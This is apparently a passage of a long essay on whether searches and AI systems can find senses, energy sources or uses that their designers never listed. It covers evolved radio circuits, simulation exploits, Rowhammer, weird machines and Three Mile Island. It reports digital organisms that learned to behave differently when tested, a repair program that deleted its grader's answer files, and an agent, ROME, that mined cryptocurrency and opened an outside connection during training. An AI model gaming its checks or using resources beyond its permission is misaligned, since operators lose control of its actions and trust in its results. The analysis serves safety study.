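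The Khepera, a small research robot, shows how large a fixed alphabet can be. It has eight infrared and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings, which gives 1,024^16 combined states, or about 1.5 × 10^48. No learning program will ever go through them all, and many of the robot's responses could surprise its programmer. But the robot will not detect a magnetic field unless the field affects one of the 16 sensors.

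Simulated evolution has the same limitation, according to Bird and Layzell, since a programmer must specify the effect of every stimulus in advance. The programmer also has to leave out most of the world, because simulating everything would be impossibly slow. Someone simulating an oscillator would probably have left out radio waves, and the search could then never have produced a circuit that receives them.

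By Bird and Layzell's definition, a sensor is not new if the programmer has already provided for the stimulus it detects. Suppose that a program contains light, sound and heat, and a simulated creature detects heat although its ancestors detected only light. One could object that this sense is new to the creature, but it does not meet the definition, because heat was already on the programmer's list. Bird and Layzell borrow a point from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued that there are infinitely many ways to divide the world into ecological niches, and that only the presence of an organism shows which divisions are niches. Similarly, they argue, nobody can list the possible stimuli before a device exists that responds to them.

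This argument is persuasive about radio waves, but Bird and Layzell sometimes claim more than it supports. They call simulating such a process "practically impossible", which leaves open whether it is possible in principle, yet they also say that only physical systems can ever construct novel sensors in the way nature does. Their paper appeared at a conference in May 2002. In the other article, whose manuscript *Leonardo* received that June, Bird and colleagues say it is undecided and controversial whether a purely computational process can generate new primitives.

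### Simulated creatures that profited from errors

The best evidence against a strong version of the claim comes from simulations that went wrong. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand stories of evolutionary searches with unexpected results. They received 90 and published 32. The stories show that such results can occur even when people wrote every line of the program. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because the editors chose stories that were interesting, and what counts as surprising is a matter of personal judgement.

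In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on how well they moved. Some of his swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The cause was Euler's method, which his simulator used to calculate motion. It advances time in short steps and treats speed and force as constant during each one. The resulting error is easiest to see in a simpler system, a weight on a spring. If its position is x, its velocity is v, its natural frequency (in radians per second) is ω and each step lasts h seconds, the method calculates the new position and velocity as

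x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x.

The energy of a real spring without friction is proportional to v² + ω²x² and stays constant. In the simulation, however, substituting the new values gives

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²).

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω². When hω is 0.01, the gain is one part in 10,000 per step. When hω is 0.3, it is 9% per step, and the energy doubles in about eight steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the same kind of error explains why slow movements looked normal while fast twitches supplied free energy. That energy came from the way he approximated the laws of motion, not from any rule in his program about twitching.

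A more indirect case arose when Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, the bottom of such a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed it out with a strong upward force. Repeating this cycle made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney's team stopped this by raising the minimum body size, changing how the time step was calculated and increasing the damping on contact with the ground.

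In that program, the rule for time steps saved computation, and the rule for collisions kept bodies above the ground. Together they made a small body a source of energy, which neither rule did alone.

In 1997, Robert Feldt ran a search for ways to control the pressure on a cable that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, so that they would stop quickly but smoothly. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, like a mileage counter that has passed its highest reading. The program therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score.

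None of these cases refutes the claim about new senses. Sims's swimmers and Cheney's robots gained energy, and Feldt's controllers gained a false score, but none of them began to detect a stimulus that was missing from the simulation. A defender of Bird and Layzell could say, in Cariani's terms, that the search had found new words in an alphabet that the code had fixed.

Bird and Layzell are right that a simulation limits what a search can find, but the cases show that the word "prespecified" is ambiguous. The code of a simulation fixes every interaction that can occur in it, apart from faults in the computer, but the programmer may be unable to list all of those interactions. Cheney's team had in effect specified that small robots would receive energy from the ground, and found this out only when the search produced some. A programmer could also connect a sensor to an unexpected stimulus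 by mistake.

### A signal with a meaning nobody intended

One of the stories comes closer to a new sense. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. They could copy themselves faster if they performed certain tasks on numbers the system gave them. Ofria wanted to prevent this kind of improvement so that he could study another effect. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

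The copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that he had supplied the same input numbers in every test. Organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test. They copied themselves quickly outside the test, where they received other numbers.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the tasks. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors during normal running.

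Ofria's organisms did not construct a sensor in Bird and Layzell's sense, because he had provided the channel through which they received numbers. He had provided the numbers for another purpose, but the organisms came to use them to respond to being tested. For anyone who relies on a test, the practical result is the same as if the organisms had grown a new sense, and no unusual physics was needed.

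### Effects outside the simulated world

A program's effects on the computer where it runs can also extend beyond the problem it is meant to solve. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a competition for programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entrant, an evolved neural network, won many games by making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

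Something similar happened with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. Many candidates suddenly received perfect scores although they were still visibly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring program treated the missing files as a perfect match for every later candidate.

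These programs acted on parts of the computer that the experimenters had left out of their description of the task, although they had not sensed anything new. Bird and Layzell's limit on simulations therefore applies only to what a program can do inside the simulated world, not to what it can do with the memory, files and other programs on the computer running the simulation.

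## Could a machine draw on an energy source nobody gave it?

A radio wave carries energy as well as information, so Layzell's radio circuits took a tiny amount of power from the air along with their signal. If a search can turn a copper track into an aerial, it might also connect a machine to an energy source that its designers never meant it to have. In two other cases from Sussex, circuits stopped when someone unplugged equipment nearby, which at first looks like an example of this.

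### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Layzell's oscilloscope connected each circuit that depended on it to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 megohms, which is so high that an engineer would normally ignore it. But by Ohm's law, a point at 5 volts would still send 5 / 10,000,000 amperes, or half a microampere, through that resistance. That can be enough to change how a transistor behaves.

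Bird and Layzell report that a simulation of the circuit worked when a plain resistor replaced the oscilloscope. A resistor can't supply energy, so the circuit cannot have needed the oscilloscope for power. Energy flowed from the circuit into the oscilloscope, where the 10-megohm resistance would turn 2.5 microwatts into heat at 5 volts. The simulation worked because its author already knew about the oscilloscope and included it.

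Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Unplugging it had apparently disturbed the circuits' voltage supply slightly, despite a high-quality power supply and extensive filtering. The iron had not been powering the oscillators, because after the computer loaded a circuit onto the board again, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off.

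Further tests showed why such a small disturbance might matter. The circuit failed to oscillate when the computer set the board's switches in a different order, even though the final connections were the same. It seems to have needed a starting condition, perhaps a stored charge, that only the original order produced. Similarly, a wound pendulum clock needs a push to start, and a knock can stop it, but the spring powers it the whole time it runs.

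Both kinds of circuit therefore ran on the supply Layzell had given them. They had come to depend on an extra condition, which made them fragile. Bird and Layzell compare them to organisms in nearly constant environments, which can specialise closely but cope poorly elsewhere.

### Devices that do run on outside energy

Engineers have built devices that need no power supply of their own, such as the crystal radio, which has no battery or mains lead. A long wire picks up the radio wave, a coil and capacitor select the station, and a diode (originally a mineral such as galena) converts the signal into a current that drives the earphones. All the energy in the sound comes from the transmitter. The sound is weak, so the listener needs sensitive earphones and can't be too far from the station. Amplifying receivers, which needed a power supply, began to replace crystal sets around 1920.

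In August 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American ambassador, W. Averell Harriman, a carving of the Great Seal of the United States with a listening device inside. The device was a metal cavity with a thin membrane, connected to an aerial. It had no battery or amplifier, and it did nothing until someone outside beamed a radio signal of the right frequency at it. Voices in the room moved the membrane, which altered the signal the device sent back.

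After the Americans discovered the device, the CIA worked with Dutch partners to develop similar ones. The first model in the series dates from 1955, but the Dutch laboratory did not have a reliable version of the cavity until 1965. Skilled engineers who already knew such a device was possible thus took about ten years to make a reliable one.

Robots can also forage by design. Engineers in Bristol built a series of robots called EcoBot, which carried microbial fuel cells. Bacteria in these cells digest food, such as dead flies, and release electrons that the robot can use as current. The cells produced so little power that EcoBot II moved only in short bursts and spent most of its time recharging. Its designers chose the food and supplied the bacteria, so its energy source was entirely foreseen.

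### How much power a circuit could collect

The power that a voltage V delivers to a resistance R is

P = V² / R.

If the radio circuits' largest output, 50 millivolts, were applied across their input impedance of 100 megohms, the power would be (0.05)² / 100,000,000 watts, or 25 picowatts (trillionths of a watt).

This is only an illustration, because it combines the voltage at the output with the impedance at the input. The circuits amplified the input voltage, so it must have been smaller, and they probably took in well under 25 picowatts. The extra output power came from the board's own supply. In an amplifier, a weak signal controls a stronger current from the supply, much as a tap controls the flow from a water main.

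AI processors need far more than 25 picowatts. Nvidia has reportedly raised the power rating of its Rubin processor from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. The new rating is about 92 trillion times as much.

A better aerial near a powerful transmitter would collect more, but still far too little. If a transmitter radiates P watts equally in all directions, the power crossing each square metre at a distance r is

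S = P / (4πr²).

Ten kilometres from a 50-kilowatt transmitter, the radio signal carries about 40 microwatts per square metre. To run one 2.3-kilowatt processor, a machine would have to capture all the radio power crossing about 58 square kilometres and convert it without loss.

Sunlight is a much richer source, providing roughly 1,000 watts per square metre at midday under a clear sky. But solar panels that convert a fifth of it into electricity would have to cover more than 11 square metres to run the same processor. A search that rearranges the connections on a circuit board can't produce a collector of that size.

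The comparison depends on present technology. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 25 picowatts could in principle power nearly nine billion erasures a second. Current processors use far more than this minimum. A future machine that came close to it could do useful work on very little power, which would weaken the argument from scarcity.

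Layzell's search also gave no advantage to a circuit that drew some of its power from the air, because the board was always on and his fitness function did not penalise electricity use. Living things often run short of energy, and natural selection has produced plants that use sunlight and animals that find food. An artificial search might likewise produce low-powered devices that collect energy if it scored them on how long they kept running in a place where energy was available.

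In today's machines, an unforeseen sense is much more plausible than an unforeseen power source. A sensor needs only enough energy to influence a current that is already flowing, whereas a new power source has to supply the current itself.

### Mining cryptocurrency on a training cluster

An AI system in a data centre has little use for stray radio waves, because its operators already supply it with plenty of electricity. A system that diverted a 2.3-kilowatt processor for one second would get as much energy as a 25-picowatt receiver could collect in 2.9 million years. The realistic concern is therefore that such a system might use power and computing capacity for something its operators did not authorise.

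*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an apparent case. The team was developing ROME, a language model that works as an agent, writing and running code, checking the results and trying again until it completes a task. ROME was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME made these attempts in sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain the effects of its code.

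Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation. The team first suspected faulty network settings or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the actions responsible.

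The team concluded that the agent had used graphics processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone control the server remotely. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the processors were an affordance, but the agent had no permission to use them for mining.

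Mining ran on electricity and computing time that Alibaba was paying for, so it gave the agent no new energy. Its output might be worth money, which could in principle buy more computing power, but the team does not report that the agent earned or spent any money.

A training cluster can have a good deal of spare capacity. The team explains that most attempts finish quickly while a few run to the maximum length, so if processors have fixed jobs, many are underused until the slowest attempts end. The team's software reassigns processors to reduce this waste. The team does not say whether the mining used idle processors, but mining on those might slow the training very little. The first warning came from the firewall, not from measurements of the training's progress.

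The researchers responded by sorting the problems in their logs into categories. For later training, they built examples with similar hazards hidden in ordinary tasks and paired them with examples of safe behaviour. They also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

### What is disputed about the ROME case

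The public evidence is the developers' own short account. It omits how long the mining lasted, how many processors it used and how much currency it produced, and it includes no extracts from the logs. Axios reported in March 2026 that the developers and Alibaba had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

Without the logs, outsiders cannot rule out a human cause. An employee or intruder might have run the mining software, although the match between the alerts and the agent's activity makes this less likely. Someone might also have planted instructions in a file that the agent read during a task, in which case the logs would still show the agent starting the mining. The team says the behaviour arose without any explicit instruction. The team knew about planted instructions, since it used them in its later safety tests, but it does not explain how it ruled them out here.

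It is also uncertain which model was responsible. Axios and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) both name ROME. The developers refer only to "the agent", and they describe the incident in a section about preparing training data. They had used several other language models to produce such data, so one of those might have done the mining. But they say they matched the alerts with records from reinforcement learning, and they attribute the behaviour to that stage, which makes ROME, or an earlier version of it, the more likely candidate.

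Accounts differ most on why the agent did it. The developers call the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but do not define the phrase. Semafor connects the case with "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that a powerful AI would have reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, whatever its final goal was. On this reading, the agent mined currency because money would be useful for its task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejects the suggestion that the agent made a conscious choice and attributes the mining to training it to achieve a high score.

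Both readings go beyond the published evidence. The developers say that mining was unnecessary for the tasks, and they do not show that it raised the agent's score or that the agent had any plan for the money. *Let It Flow* describes a reinforcement learning system that gives each complete attempt a single score, so when an attempt succeeds, training may reinforce an irrelevant action along with the steps that solved the task. That could explain why mining recurred even if the agent had no motive for it, but not why the agent first tried it. The developers do not report an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations, such as retraining the agent with a penalty for mining and comparing its scores.

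## Why can designers not list everything a system's parts can do together?

The third premise of the argument for loss of control is that designers cannot list in advance every use that a search might find. The simplest reason is that a system's parts can combine in too many ways to check. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. Thompson's circuit had 100 cells, which gives 4,950 pairs and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets. Someone who tested a billion subsets every second would need about 40 trillion years to finish, and would still miss some cases, because parts can also act in different orders and at different temperatures.

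### What the counting argument leaves out

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because most combinations do nothing of interest and engineers deliberately prevent many of the others. If each cell in a 10 by 10 grid affects only the cells next to it in its row and column, engineers have 180 pairs to check instead of 4,950. The design restrictions that Thompson dropped exist largely to reduce the number of interactions in this way.

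Testers also don't need a separate test for every combination. Suppose the parts are 100 switches, and a fault appears only when two particular switches have particular settings. Ten tests are enough to trigger it. Every switch is off in the first test, and each switch is on in exactly five of the other nine. There are 126 ways to choose those five tests, so each switch can have a different pattern. Any two switches are both off in the first test. They are both on in at least one of the other nine, because two sets of five tests chosen from nine must overlap. Since their patterns differ but contain the same number of "ons", each switch is also on at least once while the other is off. The ten tests therefore cover all four settings of all 4,950 pairs. Faults that depend on three or four switches take more tests to trigger, but far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ possible combinations.

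This method works only if the tester has listed all the switches and can recognise a fault. Layzell's experiment met neither condition. Some of his circuits depended on an oscilloscope or a soldering iron that nobody had counted as a part, and the radio circuits' high scores made them look like successes. The better arguments for the third premise are therefore about what goes on the list.

### Rows of memory that disturb their neighbours

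In computer memory, engineers did not list a real interaction between parts. Dynamic memory (DRAM), the main memory of nearly all computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows, and the memory controller must open a whole row to read any bit in it. The charge leaks away, so the controller refreshes each row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Programmers rely on the assumption that reading one address has no effect on any other.

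Tests first published in 2014 showed that this was false. In *RowHammer*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) describe repeatedly opening one row of memory, once every 55 nanoseconds for 64 milliseconds, or more than a million times, and then checking the rest of the module. In 110 of 129 modules, bits changed in rows that nobody had accessed. As few as 139,000 openings could cause an error, and a single 2-gigabyte module could have as many as ten million errors.

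The effect appeared as manufacturers made memory cells smaller and closer together, which increased the electrical disturbance between them. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, and all the modules from 2012 and 2013 were vulnerable. Routine checks were unlikely to reveal the effect. Kim and colleagues estimated that a complete test could take days or weeks, and the cells that failed were almost never the ones that normally leaked charge fastest. Operating systems depend on the same abstraction to keep programs apart, and in 2015 researchers at Google used the effect to take over an entire computer.

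The list was still incomplete after engineers discovered this interaction. Mutlu (2023), a member of the original team, recalls in *Retrospective* that manufacturers built protection into later chips and claimed these chips were free of the problem, until researchers found a way around the protection in 2020. In 2023, researchers reported a related effect, caused by keeping a row open for a long time.

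Kim and colleagues found errors only in the two rows next to the one they opened. But opening a row also changes the voltage on the columns that cross it, and those columns extend into neighbouring blocks of memory. In *ColumnDisturb* (2025), Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues tested 220 chips from the three major manufacturers and found that one row could disturb cells in as many as 3,072 rows through the columns. In most chips this took longer than the normal interval between refreshes, but in one module it happened within that interval, in 63.6 milliseconds. Anyone who had listed only adjacent rows would have missed nearly all of the rows that could be disturbed.

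### Programs in states nobody intended

A changed bit can also cause trouble through the software that goes on using it. The security researcher Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, starts from the idea that a programmer has an intended machine in mind, with a limited set of states and rules for moving between them. The programmer then writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate that machine. The computer has many more possible states than the machine it imitates, and Dullien divides them into three groups:

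- Sane states each represent a state of the intended machine.
- Transitory states occur briefly while the computer moves from one sane state to another, and always lead to the intended one.
- Weird states are all the rest.

A signal with red, green and amber lamps illustrates this. It stores a three-bit number, where 0 means red, 1 means green and 2 means amber. Each press of a button adds 1, and if the result is 3, the program resets it to 0. The program then lights the red lamp if the number is 0, the green lamp if its last bit is 1, and the amber lamp if its middle bit is 1. In normal use the signal goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Before each reset, the number is 3 for an instant, a transitory state.

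If a fault flips the first bit while the signal is green, 001 becomes 101, or 5. The green lamp stays on, so nothing looks wrong. The next press gives 6, which lights the amber lamp. The press after that gives 7, or 111, which lights green and amber together. Three bits can't hold a larger number, so one more press returns the number to 0 and the signal turns red. No line of the program calls for green and amber together. They light together because the program applies correct rules to a number those rules were not written for.

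Dullien calls the unintended computer that appears in this way a weird machine. Each input acts as an instruction, because it makes the program transform one weird state into another. The signal has only one kind of input and eight possible numbers, so anyone could write out everything it can do. A real program accepts many kinds of input, and whoever chooses their order is in effect programming a computer that nobody designed. Even the toy computer in Dullien's paper has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, and the number of ways to fill them has more than 631,000 digits.

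Most of those states are surely useless, so the objection to the counting argument applies here too. But experts have been poor at judging which ones are useless. Dullien cites several flaws that much of the security and computer science community thought nobody could exploit, until someone did. One article in Communications of the ACM describes weird machines as endemic to the attacked system, whereas people had previously blamed a programmer's error. Still, skilled people were searching for harmful uses in these cases. The cases show that such uses can exist unnoticed, but not how often a search without that aim would find one.

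### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar argument about industrial plants in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems have interactive complexity, which means their parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Some are also tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

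His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers were clearing a blockage in the equipment that purified water for the steam generators. Water apparently leaked into an air line that controlled valves, and the main pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left valves closed after maintenance, so no water from them reached the steam generators for eight minutes.

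With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure rose. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed it was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open, not whether it was open.

The operators also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure in the cooling system. It was rising because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. The operators had learned in training never to let this tank fill completely, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water while the reactor was running short of water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half the core melted.

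None of these faults would have been disastrous alone. The indicator light was accurate as long as the valve responded to its signal, and the rule about the tank was sensible as long as the cooling system was full of water. The designers had assumed that both conditions would hold, but neither did once the valve stuck.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded by studying organisations that had few accidents despite running complex, tightly coupled systems. They found that crews on US Navy aircraft carriers trained constantly, that several people checked the same things, and that even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw a danger. In a crisis, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

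The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear war had happened, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory explained the record better. The two sides disagree mainly about whether good organisation can prevent accidents, and much less about whether anyone can list the causes. A carrier crew that trains people to notice surprises has accepted that its list is incomplete. Its methods also depend on people having time to notice a problem and act, a condition that also mattered in Wiener's argument about fast machines.

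### New uses for old parts

Unlike accidents, evolution often combines parts in useful ways. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that helps an organism in a way natural selection did not originally shape it for. The feature may have had no function before, or a different one, as with feathers, which probably kept animals warm before any of them could fly. Gould and Vrba borrowed an example from Darwin, who noted that the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have these gaps too, so the gaps cannot have evolved to make birth easier.

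The copper tracks on Layzell's board were an exaptation in this sense, since he installed them to carry current and they came to serve as an aerial. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that nearly every adaptation began as something else, so exaptation is an ordinary part of Darwinian evolution and hardly a separate category. If he is right, new uses for old parts are even more common than a separate term suggests. Exaptation shows that a search can find such uses without anyone predicting them, though it does not prove that nobody could have.

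The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the stronger claim that nobody could list such uses in advance. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give the example of a screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Each use relies on only some of the object's properties, and which ones matter depends on the user's goals and on what else is available, both of which change all the time. One use also does not imply another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so nobody could deduce from its use as a paperweight that the block has corners hard enough to break a coconut.

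A physicist who knew the engine block's mass, shape and hardness could work out whether it would crack a coconut, but someone would have to think of coconuts first. Those properties may imply all the block's uses, even if the uses don't imply one another, but a description of them doesn't list the uses to check. Someone could write a very long list without contradicting Kauffman's argument, and Roli and colleagues say only that the number of uses is indefinite, not infinite. Their examples support the modest conclusion that no one can know that a list is complete, which is all the third premise requires.

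### Can an algorithm discover a new use?

Roli and colleagues also argue that only living things can discover new affordances. If they are right, this undermines the argument that people could lose control of a machine, because that argument assumes that searches and AI agents can find uses that nobody listed.

One argument starts from the idea that an algorithm needs an ontology, a fixed set of objects, properties and relations to work with. The algorithm can combine these in a huge number of ways, as a child combines Lego bricks, but it can't add to them, as the child can by cutting up the bricks or taping them together. An organism has needs because it must keep itself alive, and its needs make some features of the world matter to it. An algorithm has no needs, so it has no basis for picking out a feature that its programmer left out. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger,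 2023) makes the same contrast between algorithms and living systems, which produce themselves and can therefore set their own goals.

Roli and colleagues argue that giving the algorithm a body would not help. They imagine a robot that must open a coconut using only an engine block. Moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it could not tell that this matters more than the block's being able to slide to the left. If the solution takes several steps and only the last brings a reward, the robot can succeed only by luck.

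Layzell's radio circuits are a counterexample to part of this argument. His genetic algorithm did not represent aerials or radio waves, but it still produced circuits that used both, because those effects were present in the physical board. The algorithm could keep a new use without representing it.

The radio is evidence that an algorithm can exploit a property no one listed, but not that it can recognise that property as an opportunity for goals of its own. Layzell chose the goal, and only the researchers recognised the copper tracks as an aerial. Roli and colleagues could correctly reply that the radio was not a discovery for the algorithm, but their argument treats these two abilities together. The first alone is often enough to make a machine unsafe, since a program that uses an unlisted resource may do damage whether or not it understands what it has found.

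They have a stronger case about searches that get no reward along the way. Layzell's search made no progress until he rewarded mere noise, and Thompson's made none until he gave credit for slight improvements. A new use that requires several unrewarded steps is much harder for a search to find. Natural selection faces the same difficulty, but exaptation is one way around it, because a part can be useful for one reason until it becomes useful for another.

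Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that deep learning systems find patterns that nobody specified. They answer that the training method and data still define the ontology "implicitly". The word "implicitly" makes this claim very hard to refute, because anything a program does could be called implicit in it, just as flight could be called implicit in the chemistry of the first living cell.

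Language models raise a more practical difficulty. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find the coconut solution if a programmer told it that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but they regard this as cheating because the programmer has supplied the answer. But when a model is trained on a large part of the internet, its training data probably includes facts of this kind about almost every common object. Even if the model can only recombine what is in that data, it may be able to find most everyday uses. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* disputes another step in the argument, the claim that an algorithm's actions do not arise from its own history. The commenter argues that a model's learned weights and the text it is working on amount to such a history.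 This is a fair point about memory, but it doesn't show that a model has needs.

In response to the last objection they discuss, Roli and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell from behaviour whether a system is a real agent or an algorithm that imitates one. They defend their theory by arguing that it explains more about living things. This objection is the most important one here, because if a real agent and an imitation behave alike, the theory gives no assurance about what an AI system will do.

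### Unforeseen by whom?

Whether a capability is unforeseen depends on who was trying to foresee it. Cariani defines emergence relative to an observer's model of a device, which specifies the quantities to measure and predicts how they will change. The device's behaviour is emergent for that observer if it departs so far from the model that the observer has to add something new. The behaviour of Layzell's board would have been emergent for someone who modelled it as transistors and switches, who would have needed to add the computers in the room, but not for someone whose model included the computers from the beginning.

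Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a mathematical definition of a related idea. Their system produces a series of things, such as designs for aircraft, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of a prediction about item T by an observer who has seen the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The series is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ > T with

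E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

So an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something harder to predict later on. The series is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

which means that seeing more of the past always improves the prediction. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise fails this test, because once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed, nothing new remains. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails too, because earlier channels don't help anyone predict the next.

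Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, a student and a very advanced alien looking at a series of aircraft designs. The mouse can't learn from the designs and the alien finds nothing new in them, so the system that produces them is open-ended only for the student.

The definition is imperfect as a measure of surprise because it only requires the prediction error to keep rising, even if the increases shrink and the error approaches a fixed limit. It also applies to an endless series, whereas a single unexpected capability can cause an accident. But the distinction between novelty and learnability is useful for single cases. The radio and Thompson's tone discriminator were both hard to predict, but the radio was fairly easy to understand afterwards, while part of the discriminator remains unexplained.

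Events that "nobody could have foreseen" are often ones that someone could have foreseen but the people responsible did not. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators, like those later at Three Mile Island, cut back the emergency cooling because the pressurizer was filling. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo warning that this could uncover the core, but the company did not send new instructions to its customers in time.

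Something similar happened with computer memory. Mutlu says that people in the industry knew about the problem in 2012, before his team published anything. His team already knew that reading data could disturb nearby cells in flash memory, and wanted to find out how common this was in DRAM. They could not have named the affected cells beforehand, but they had a good idea of what kind of interaction to look for. The third premise is therefore stronger as a claim about complete, detailed lists than as a claim about kinds of interaction, which someone with experience of a similar system may already know.

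### What a formal proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover an enormous number of states without listing them. Dullien demonstrates this with a small program that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Nobody should have a better chance of obtaining a secret than of guessing its password. He then imagines an attacker who can stop the program at any moment and flip any single bit of its memory, except in seven protected cells.

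Dullien compares two versions of the program. One keeps the secrets in a plain table, and the other uses linked lists, in which each entry records where the next one is. In the linked version, one flipped bit can make the program treat the wrong data as a password, which can let the attacker obtain a secret. In the table version, Dullien shows that a flipped bit can have only five kinds of effect. For each kind, an attacker who couldn't flip bits could get the same information with at most 10,000 extra steps, which is a negligible advantage when there are over four billion possible passwords. His argument therefore covers all the weird states without examining them one by one.

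However, Dullien's proof assumes that the program is secure when nothing disturbs its memory, and that the attacker flips only one bit, once. Kim and colleagues found as many as four errors in a single cache line, the small block of data that a processor fetches at one time. Dullien's theorem would not apply to such a chip, because the one-bit assumption would not hold.

An engineer could try to avoid this by proving something about a more detailed model that included the physics of the memory cells. The proof would still apply to the device only as far as the model matched it. Making a model match a device is difficult even for an effect that researchers have studied for years. The best earlier simulations predicted that when software repeatedly opens the rows on both sides of a memory cell, bits change only from 1 to 0. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports that bits in real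 chips change in both directions, and that the changes from 0 to 1 begin after fewer openings. Its simulations reproduced this only after they included the different distances of the two rows from the cell and the uneven distribution of defects that trap electrons. The researchers knew what to correct because they could compare the model with measurements from real chips. Their work covers disturbance between rows, so a proof based on it would not guarantee anything about the disturbance through columns that Yüksel and colleagues discovered.

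## Do neural networks acquire senses and abilities that nobody put there?

Most of the cases so far come from circuits, memory chips and small evolved programs. The fourth premise of the argument for loss of control is that developers make AI systems by searches of the same general kind. Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which calculate an output from an input using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers choose the training examples and the measure of error, but they usually do not specify which features of the input the network should use.

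### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

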